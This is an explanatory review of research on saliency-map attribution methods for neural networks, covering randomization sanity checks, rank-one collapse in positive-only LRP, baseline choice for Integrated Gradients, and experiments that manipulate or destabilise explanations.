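Nie and colleagues extend the result to deep random networks by arguing that the signals reaching the first layer behave approximately like the small network's random top-layer weights. This agrees with an experiment on VGG-16, a standard network with 16 layers of weights. When the weights were random, Guided Backpropagation and the DeconvNet produced detailed copies of the input, while the gradient produced noise.

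The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random numbers. Trained filters point in only some directions. Those in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later layers filter out more patches. The map becomes a partial copy of the picture that keeps the object's outlines but loses much of the background, so it looks more like an explanation than a full copy would.

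Nie and colleagues need a separate argument to show that this partial copy is the same for every class, and the one they give is weak. They picked two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that the two neurons' weights had very similar histograms, and inferred that the signals sent back from any two neurons in the layer are almost the same. But two neurons can have identical weight histograms even when their large weights are on quite different features.

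Their experiments are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or the DeconvNet, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same.

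In a further experiment to find which layers matter, the team loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a given layer and left the rest random. Guided Backpropagation's map lost more background as the number of trained convolutional layers grew, but once all of them were trained, training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. When the team instead randomized only the first convolutional layer of a trained network, the map became blurry.

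Guided Backpropagation therefore does depend on some of the weights, which conflicts with the original report that its maps never changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the weight test in *When Explanations Lie* and got different maps. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The bug also supports the NIPS referee's suspicion about the Guided Grad-CAM pictures. The main criticism of Guided Backpropagation still holds, because in the repeated test its map did not change when the last layer, which turns features into a decision, was randomized.

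### How positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods fail in a similar way, for a different mathematical reason. Several of them use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that counts only positive contributions. With zᵢⱼ again standing for the activation of neuron i times the weight connecting it to neuron j, and z⁺ for max(z, 0), the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

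Each layer's fractions form a matrix with no negative entries. The backward pass multiplies the matrices for all layers and applies the product to a vector that marks the class.

Sixt's team proved that such a product tends towards a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector c. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c. Heatmaps do not show the scale of that multiple, so they look the same whichever class the calculation started from.

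The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of the first matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Each column of the next product is a sum of these vectors with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone. Every further layer narrows the cone until it is almost a single direction.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. Each layer sends 80% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second. It sends 30% of the second neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 70% to the second. The table gives the relevance of the two inputs for a class whose logit is the first neuron and for one whose logit is the second.

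| Layers | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.450, 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 |

After one layer, the two classes have opposite explanations. After ten, no viewer could tell their heatmaps apart.

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutions slow the process because each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours. To test how closely real networks approach the theorem's result, the team replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, sent both back towards the input, and measured the cosine of the angle between them at every layer. A cosine of 1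 means that the vectors point the same way, so only the scale and sign of the starting vector still matter. The test used 200 images on each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

| Method | Do the vectors align? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0), Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes | Non-negative matrices, covered by the theorem |
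| LRP with some negative contributions (α = 2, β = 1) | Yes | Shown by measurement only |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Yes | Each layer favours the main direction of variation in the data; for PatternAttribution the argument is partly empirical |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | A ReLU on the backward signal, a separate mechanism |
| LRP in its basic form | No | Equivalent to gradient times input in these networks |
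| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions mix |

For every method that aligned, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. With the positive-only version of LRP, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. Giving negative contributions more weight (α = 5, β = 4) reduced the alignment on VGG-16 but made the maps rather noisy.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, as some of the failing methods do, but unlike in those methods, a negative weight can turn a positive contribution into a negative one, or the reverse. When the researchers removed this exchange to test whether it mattered, the modified DeepLIFT aligned like the failing methods.

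The loss of class information was also visible in the maps. For a picture of a cat and a dog, positive-only LRP on VGG-16 gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The structural similarity between the map for a picture's true class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the aligning methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard datasets mostly have one object per picture, so a map that highlights the object looks right for the only class anyone asks about. The problem may hardly matter in some applications, such as classifiers that detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They argue that local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and that the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

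An existing partial remedy uses the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers at the top and one that favors positive contributions for the convolutional layers. With this remedy, the maps for VGG-16 changed when the weights were randomized, but mainly because some regions became brighter and others dimmer. The fine detail inside each region stayed the same, since the vectors still aligned as they passed through the convolutional layers. A viewer could therefore learn roughly where the evidence lay, but would be wrong to interpret the details.

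### Whether the maps show what the network used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps resemble the input but interpret this more favourably. In their view, a map from Guided Backpropagation or positive-only LRP shows which information in the picture the network used to reach its decision, and should not be read as a list of importance scores.

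They analyse both methods, along with RectGrad and Deep Taylor Decomposition, under one definition. Each method deletes negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the signal closer to the activations of the layer below. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that the map approximates the input if the random weights are distributed evenly over all directions. This is a weaker condition than the normal distribution that Nie's team assumed. The proof does not apply directly to deeper networks, because the backward signal and the activations are no longer independent. For these networks, a second theorem shows that a signal already aligned with a layer's activations produces a map closer to the input than a random signal would, provided that the layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Random weights in large layers nearly meet this condition,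 but trained weights meet it less closely, and their maps resemble the input less.

Zheng and colleagues also dispute the rank-one explanation. They argue that if the upper layers had no influence, changing them should not change the map. When they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and one row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. This shows that the maps can respond to the upper layers, but it is less convincing as a refutation, because matrices that are almost all zeros may well have empty columns or columns at right angles, which Sixt's theorem excludes.

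Their reading is plausible for trained networks. In their examples, the map of a bird omits the leaves and branches, apparently because the background does not activate neurons in the higher layers. They also fed the maps back into a small classifier as images. When the classifier's decision changed little, its original answer was more likely to be correct. The maps must therefore contain information that matters to the model, though an edge drawing of the object might give the same result.

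But none of this makes the maps sensitive to the class. If a picture contains a cat and a dog and the map for "cat" shows both, then both animals may have activated the upper layers. The last layer determines which of those activations count for "cat" and which count against it, and the map leaves that step out. The one-layer theorem implies this problem, since it gives approximately the input as the map for every class. The main experiments change the weights and activations but do not address the choice of class. Zheng's account is best taken as a proposal to use the maps to study what information gets through the network, so an engineer who wants to know why the answer was "cat" and not "dog" still needs a different method.

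### Limits for methods that do depend on the weights

Integrated Gradients avoids the rank-one problem because it averages ordinary gradients, but it has other limits, some of which concern what users want to learn. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that many popular methods, including the gradient, LRP, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give importance to features that have no statistical association with the answer. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can be added. Suppose that one measurement is signal plus noise, a second is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement by itself contains no information about the signal, but the model uses it, so a faithful attribution has to include it. A doctor who concluded from the score that this measurement is a symptom would be misreading a correct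 explanation of the model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at telling how the model behaves near the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are two such methods. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler functions, the model's attributions are the sum of theirs.

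Three small functions of one feature show why. Each could be a tiny ReLU network, and the baseline is 0 and the input 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness alone gives a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for all three models. But a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. Suppose an analyst who sees the score 1 predicts with probability q that an increase will raise the output. She is right about the first model with probability q and about the third with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always sum to 1, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin.

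The example extends by linearity to models that add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, Integrated Gradients scores each feature by how much its function changed between the baseline and the input, so the same ambiguity arises for every feature.

The proof requires a model whose behaviour can change somewhere between the baseline and the input, and a question about a neighbourhood of the input small enough to leave room for that change. Neural networks are easily flexible enough. The result covers the worst case, so it does not show that Integrated Gradients misleads on a typical trained network. However, the score alone cannot guarantee a correct answer, so any confidence in the answer has to come from further knowledge about the model.

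The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. For a very small change, the gradient gives the right answer in all three cases. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. In the example, computing the output at 2.1 answers the question.

A method can pass a weight randomization test and still be subject to this result. Replacing the weights of any of the three models with random numbers would almost certainly change the output at 2, and therefore the Integrated Gradients score. Integrated Gradients would pass the test, but a score of 1 would still be compatible with a rising, flat or falling output.

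## Re-examinations of the randomization tests

Later critics of the randomization tests mostly accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. They dispute whether the tests measure this dependence, since the results also vary with how software draws the heatmaps, which images researchers choose, and how noisy the heatmaps are.

### The multiplier, the signs and the metric

Sundararajan and Taly blamed the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients on the discarded signs and on the black pixels of a digit, which score zero whatever the weights are. The effect of the black pixels is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the order of the remaining absolute scores is unrelated, the rank correlation between two large maps is about

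ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Roughly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so two unrelated networks would produce a correlation close to 1 on MNIST.

Sundararajan and Taly coloured the scores by sign and found that, as they randomized the network, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative and scores that had covered whole strokes became disjointed. The sum of the scores for the original label, which a rescaled heatmap does not show, also fell towards zero.

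Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at heatmaps rather than lists of numbers, and they say explicitly that they have not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy. Their experiment covered one method on 50 digits. It undermines the original conclusion about the scores but not the criticism of the heatmaps.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the resemblance between maps before and after randomization comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients maps with and without the multiplier x − x′ while randomizing an Inception network from the top. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was almost half that of the maps with it. DeepLIFT's maps also became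 sensitive to the weights once they removed its multiplier. Guided Backpropagation has no such multiplier, so multiplying by the input cannot explain why it fails the test.

Removing the multiplier leaves an average slope, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. The two versions measure different things, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare both.

They ran the same test on BERT, a language model that they trained further to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the top layer was randomized. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the scores along this list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, which they suggest is why the multiplier has no visible effect. They conclude that saliency maps for text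 are more sensitive to the model's weights than those for images.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. They also report Spearman rank correlation for both, and its typical value dropped to about zero for both the image network and BERT. The apparent difference between images and text may therefore be due as much to the metric as to the data.

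### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the tests but changed the attribution method. They noticed that when a digit classifier is given an image of a 3, the 3 is visible in the gradient-times-input maps for all ten classes. Many pixels count in favour of several classes at once. A map for one class cannot show this overlap, so they made the classes compete for pixels.

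Completeness makes the competition possible. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient-times-input scores for a class sum exactly to its logit, so a pixel's score can be read as its vote for that class. On VGG-19, which has bias terms, Gupta and Arora found that the sum still rose roughly in a straight line with the logit. The chosen class keeps a positive pixel only if no other class scores it higher, and a negative pixel only if no other class scores it lower. All other pixels become zero. With made-up scores for three classes, where the network predicts A:

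| Pixel | Class A | Class B | Class C | Map for A after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The modified method passed the randomization tests. On VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, its map of a bird went almost blank when Gupta and Arora randomized the last layer or any other single layer, while the ordinary gradient-times-input map still showed the bird. In the label test, its maps for a network trained on shuffled digit labels no longer had the shape of the digit. Competition also helped LRP, although traces of the bird remained in its map.

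This result follows almost directly from the design. Under random weights, each of the k classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so Gupta and Arora estimate that the method removes the pixel from the chosen class's map with probability 1 − 1/k. The method can also keep pixels with negative scores, which roughly doubles the share that remains, to about 2/k. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the map is still about 99.8% blank.

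However, competition does not make every method pass the tests. An edge detector gives a pixel the same score for every class, and the published rule keeps tied pixels, so the edge map would be unchanged and still fail. Competition works on gradient times input because that method's scores differ between classes, even though the heatmaps look alike.

Gupta and Arora also explain why the map survives in a trained network. The predicted class's scores must sum to its logit, which is often two or four times the other logits, so the gradient and the image must be correlated. When both are scaled to length one, their inner product is about 0.1 to 0.2 on real data, against about 0.01 for two unrelated vectors of 10,000 numbers. This correlation gives the predicted class an advantage in the competition. A blank map is therefore informative about the weights, because it indicates that no class has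 this advantage.

None of this establishes that the surviving pixels are the ones the network used. Gupta and Arora judged by eye that their maps are comparable in quality to the ordinary ones. In the table, pixel 2 adds 3 to the logit of A but scores zero. That score may suit someone who wants to know what distinguished A from B, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know what raised the logit of A. Passing the tests does not show which of these a map measures. Gupta and Arora suggest looking for subtler checks, since the existing ones disrupt the network so heavily.

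### Changing the task

Adebayo and colleagues used images that mostly contain one central object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could make a sound method fail the randomization tests. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. If a random network happens to represent its input well, correct maps of both that network and the trained one may highlight the digit. The two maps then agree for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.

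They put this in the language of causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The task T determines which network training produces (T → M) and which pictures the researchers use (T → X). Both the network and the picture affect the saliency map (M → S and X → S). Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of M on S. To correct for it, they average over tasks. For a picture x, the effect of training is

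Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random network.

"Confounder" is arguably the wrong word, because the tests already compare both networks on the same picture, which holds X fixed and blocks the only indirect path from M to S in the graph. The effect of training on the map may still be large for one task and small for another, which is a good reason to test on more than one task.

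In their simplest experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network, although the two maps are almost the same for the standard task. They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label.

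Another task used pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of classes that included "espresso" and "banana", the other came from a group that included "baboon" and "payphone", and the label depended only on the first photograph. After the network was trained to about 77% accuracy, its maps highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon. The maps of a random network, and of the same network before this training, highlighted both.

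These results fit the finding of Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation does respond to trained convolutional layers. A network that has learned to disregard the baboon presumably filters it out in those layers. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks and did not compare explanations for two classes within one network, a comparison in which Guided Backpropagation is uninformative.

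Yona and Greenfeld's results also count against the tests, because nearly every method passes if its map only has to change on some task. They accept this and conclude that the condition may be too weak to separate the existing methods. They suggest comparing methods on engineered tasks for which the correct map is known.

### Noise and the layers that stay trained

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examined why Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the weight test but well in a blurring test. Blurring the regions that these methods scored highest affected the output more than blurring those scored highest by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This held for three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Binder, who had helped to develop LRP, and his colleagues traced the conflicting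 results to the weight test in two ways.

One concerns noise. For two maps with unrelated pixel values, the covariance in the SSIM formula is zero, and the whole expression can be no larger than

c₂ / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)

If each variance is ten times the constant c₂, the limit is 1/21, or about 0.05. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that produced new random noise each time would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to behave statistically much like noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the network from the noisiness of the maps. In the 2023 published version, they add that tuning an attribution method to do well in the test may select a noisier one.

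Noise lowers the similarity between saliency maps computed before and after randomization, so the gradient's pass is weaker evidence that its maps depend on what the model learned. The failures of other methods still stand, because noise cannot explain why a map stays the same.

Their other argument concerns the failures. Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers trained until the end, so the partly randomized network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

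Strong signals tend to persist too. Suppose that φ produces l strong activations and s weak ones, and every strong one is at least K times as large as any weak one. A neuron with random weights adds them all up. The probability that the weak activations outweigh a positive contribution from the strong ones is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(s/l))

With K = 5 and equal numbers of strong and weak activations, this limit is about 6%. The regions that activated the lower layers most will therefore usually still contribute most to the output, even though the output is now meaningless. The protection weakens when there are many weak activations, and with a hundred for every strong one, the limit rises to 35%.

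Binder's team kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized the remaining layers five times and drew LRP maps. In every map, the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. However, the team used an LRP rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues had shown that such rules preserve fine detail anyway. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the detail survived because of the unchanged lower layers or because of the rule, since either would produce these maps.

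The team's evidence from ResNet-34 is more convincing because it does not rely on any attribution method. ResNets contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When the team randomized one convolutional layer near the top, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values. The network had changed little, so a faithful map should also change little. This defence applies only when researchers randomize a single layer, because cascading randomization starts with the layer that produces the logits.

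Both arguments apply only to how strongly a region contributes, not to whether it supports or opposes the class. Once the top layers are random, a strongly active region that supported "golf ball" in the trained network is as likely to oppose it as to support it. A faithful signed map should therefore change a great deal at the first step, but a map of absolute values need not. Binder and colleagues agree that the mismatch is worst for absolute scores. This does little to defend Guided Backpropagation, whose maps do not distinguish between classes even when every layer is trained.

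### Repaired versions of the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix these faults with two new versions of the test. They had first proposed these versions in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

The Smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, and compares the averages for the trained and randomized networks. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers cannot pass on their strong activations. Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, as expected from Binder's argument, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or positive-only LRP.

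Averaging narrowed the gap between methods only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and that a user who sees the raw map will see the noise.

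The Efficient version drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much this rises when every layer is random:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),  ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e is the original map, ê the map of the random network, and pᵢ the share of pixels in bin i. The idea is that a network without knowledge gives less orderly outputs, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly too. If 85% of the original scores fall in one of four bins and 5% in each of the other three, the entropy is 0.59. If the random network's scores are spread evenly across the bins, the entropy is 1.39, and q is about 1.36.

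This measure also has limitations. A histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If a map's highlights moved from a dog to a cat, its entropy could stay the same and the map would count as unchanged. The measure also puts gradient methods, which SSIM favored, at a disadvantage, because a map that is noisy from the start can't become much noisier.

Hedström's team compared ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset. Under the Efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. Its higher rank may not reflect greater faithfulness, since Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation returns a fuller copy of the image when the weights are random, and a fuller copy could well have a more varied histogram. No method ranked best in every setting. The random map ranked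 lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

Hedström's team also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give similar results after a trivial disturbance of the input or network and different results after a severe one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. In 16 comparisons, the Efficient version came first nine times, the Smooth version seven times and the original never, though many margins were smaller than the variation between runs. These scores measure only consistency, so a test could respond to disturbances as it should and still rank the methods wrongly.

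### Failing, passing and ranking

Failing a randomization test shows that a method is unfaithful only if two conditions hold. The randomized network must use the image differently from the trained one, and the comparison must cover everything the map is supposed to convey. If both conditions hold and the map stays the same, it cannot be right about both networks. The ResNet with one random layer violates the first condition, and judging Integrated Gradients by absolute values violates the second. Both conditions hold for Guided Backpropagation when only the last layer is random, so its failure there shows that it cannot explain the choice of a class. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization. This included Guided Backpropagation, whose change is consistent with its dependence on the lower layers.

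A method can pass the randomization tests without being faithful, and noise is not the only reason. For any method that passes, a second method could report the negative of each map, so that whatever supported the class now appears to oppose it. The rank correlation between the trained and randomized maps stays the same because both rankings are reversed. SSIM on signed maps does not change either, nor does the entropy of the histogram if the bins are symmetric around zero. The second method therefore passes by the same margin, although at most one of the two can be right about which pixels supported the class.

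The same example shows that the scores can't be used to rank methods, since a method and its opposite get the same rank. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation. The evidence supports this recommendation, because a lower similarity score can mean that the explanation depends more closely on the weights or that it is noisier, and the order of the methods changes with the metric, the task and the direction of randomization.

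## Experiments that change the explanation but not the prediction

The randomization tests change the network to see whether the map changes too. Researchers also run experiments that keep the prediction fixed, to see whether the map stays the same. They either re-encode every picture and adjust the network to compensate, or alter one picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many maps change in both cases. After a slight alteration, the change in the map may come from an instability in the network itself. Re-encoding rules this out because the network still computes the same function.

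### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a requirement they call input invariance. If a change to the input leaves a model's predictions and sensitivities as they were, the explanation should not change either. They tested it by adding the same set of numbers m to every picture in a dataset. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b₁ before its ReLU. If it receives x + m instead, a new bias b₂ = b₁ − w · m cancels the shift:

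w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + w · m + b₁ − w · m = w · x + b₁

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs are identical. The gradients are identical too, because adding a constant to a pixel doesn't affect how the output responds when that pixel changes.

Building the second network this way, instead of training it separately, guarantees that both compute the same function. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that classifiers based on different measures of distance between data points can perform similarly and have different explanations. Similar accuracy is not enough for this comparison, though, because those classifiers can also disagree about individual cases, so their explanations may differ for good reason.

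Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A second network received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different ones. Adding SmoothGrad did not change any of these results.

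A neuron with two input pixels illustrates the problem. Its weights are (2, −1), and its input is a white pixel followed by a black one.

| | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
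| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient times input gives all the credit to the white pixel in one encoding and to the black pixel in the other. Likewise, in an image of a whole digit, the white strokes have the value 0 after the shift and must score zero, so only the background and the grey edges of the strokes can receive a score.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline passed this test because the team defined black as the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the pictures. But when they added a checkerboard to every picture, this baseline failed too, like the other one they had tried. A formerly black picture became a checkerboard, while the baseline still had one value everywhere. The difference between picture and baseline now contained the checkerboard, which appeared in the map.

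They could even choose what the map would show. For a given picture x and a desired map ŝ, they computed the shift pixel by pixel:

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x

Gradient times input for the shifted picture is (x + m) · ∂S/∂x, which equals ŝ. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map ŝ and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the digit's explanation for gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it relies on how pixel values vary together across the data, and adding a constant does not change this. A viewer would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but the researchers point out that a misleading explanation would be harder to spot for audio or text.

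Guided Backpropagation passes the shift test even though it fails the test that randomizes the last layer's weights. Its backward pass depends only on the weights and on which ReLUs were on, and these are the same in both networks. PatternAttribution passes too, although its maps also lose most of the information about the class. Even an edge detector would pass the test with a uniform shift, since subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels. The constant-shift and weight tests therefore measure different qualities, and a method's results on them can't be added into a faithfulness score.

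### What the baseline has to do with it

In the shifted encoding, a baseline of zeros is a white picture. The scores (0, 1) in the table are the same ones Integrated Gradients gives in the original encoding with a white baseline of (1, 1). They correctly divide up the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for a white picture, just as (2, 0) does for a black picture. On this view neither map is wrong, because the two maps use different baselines.

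Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, defend this view with an example from climate science. They trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from simulated maps of surface temperature, and explained its estimate of 15.4°C for 2022 using two baselines. With a map of zeros, which gives an output of about 0°C, most of the credit went to a broad band around the equator. With the average map for 1850–1880, which gives 14.1°C, the credit went to places such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean. The first map of credit explains why the estimate is above 0°C, and the second explains why it is 1.3°C higher than for 1850–1880. For each baseline, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP produced almost identical maps, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method.

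The climate example also shows that the choice of zero can be arbitrary. If the maps were in Fahrenheit, a map of zeros would describe a planet at about −18°C. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise warns that zero baselines can produce counterintuitive scores. For example, if a linear medical model records gender as 0 or 1, a zero baseline gives gender no credit in the predictions for patients coded 0, and swapping the codes changes which patients those are.

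The remedy is to re-encode the baseline along with the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting property affine scale invariance, meaning that a feature's zero point and units should not affect its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the cost-sharing method on which Integrated Gradients is based has this property. In the formula for Integrated Gradients, replacing a feature xᵢ with c · xᵢ + d multiplies its distance from the baseline by c and divides the slope by c, so their product stays the same, and d cancels when the baseline is subtracted. Each pixel can have its own d, so the proof also covers the checkerboard and the cat.

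Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the original comparison "lacks fairness" because the black baseline moved with the data while the zero baseline stayed fixed. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the pictures, the map returned to its original form. Tan reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift. According to the proof, it should have worked if the network compensates exactly for the shift, so the failure probably comes from how Tan set up the experiment.

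The gradient does not have this invariance, and it passed the original test partly because the test shifted the inputs rather than changing their units. If a model receives a person's height in centimetres instead of metres, the gradient for height becomes a hundred times smaller, while the other gradients stay the same. Height then looks much less important on a chart of gradients, even though the model gives every person the same output. The gradient is still correct as a rate per unit, but a reader has to know the unit to interpret it.

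This defence works well for Integrated Gradients, whose users can choose the baseline, but less well for gradient times input and LRP, which, as Mamalakis and colleagues note, have a built-in zero baseline that users are often unaware of. It also helps little in the cat example, where a baseline of zeros corresponds to the picture −m in the original encoding, a faint negative of the shift. The map may correctly explain why the output for the digit differs from the output for that picture, but nobody would want to know this.

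Using a fixed picture as the baseline removes the dependence on the encoding, but someone still has to choose the picture. Mamalakis and colleagues think a single neutral baseline should be enough for classification, since the classes already define the alternatives. Researchers disagree about what counts as neutral. Tan proposes the input for which the model spreads its probabilities most evenly over the classes, while *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) looks for one on the boundary between classes. Other researchers average over many baselines, and *FRInGe* (2026) still describes the choice as a recurring practical problem.

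### Altering a picture slightly

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network and the encoding alone and changed the picture. They call an explanation fragile if a second picture exists that looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a very different explanation. To find such a picture, they searched for a change δ that solves

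maximize D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted label

where I is the saliency map and D measures how much it has changed. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew the highlights into a region of the team's choice. Each search took up to 300 small steps.

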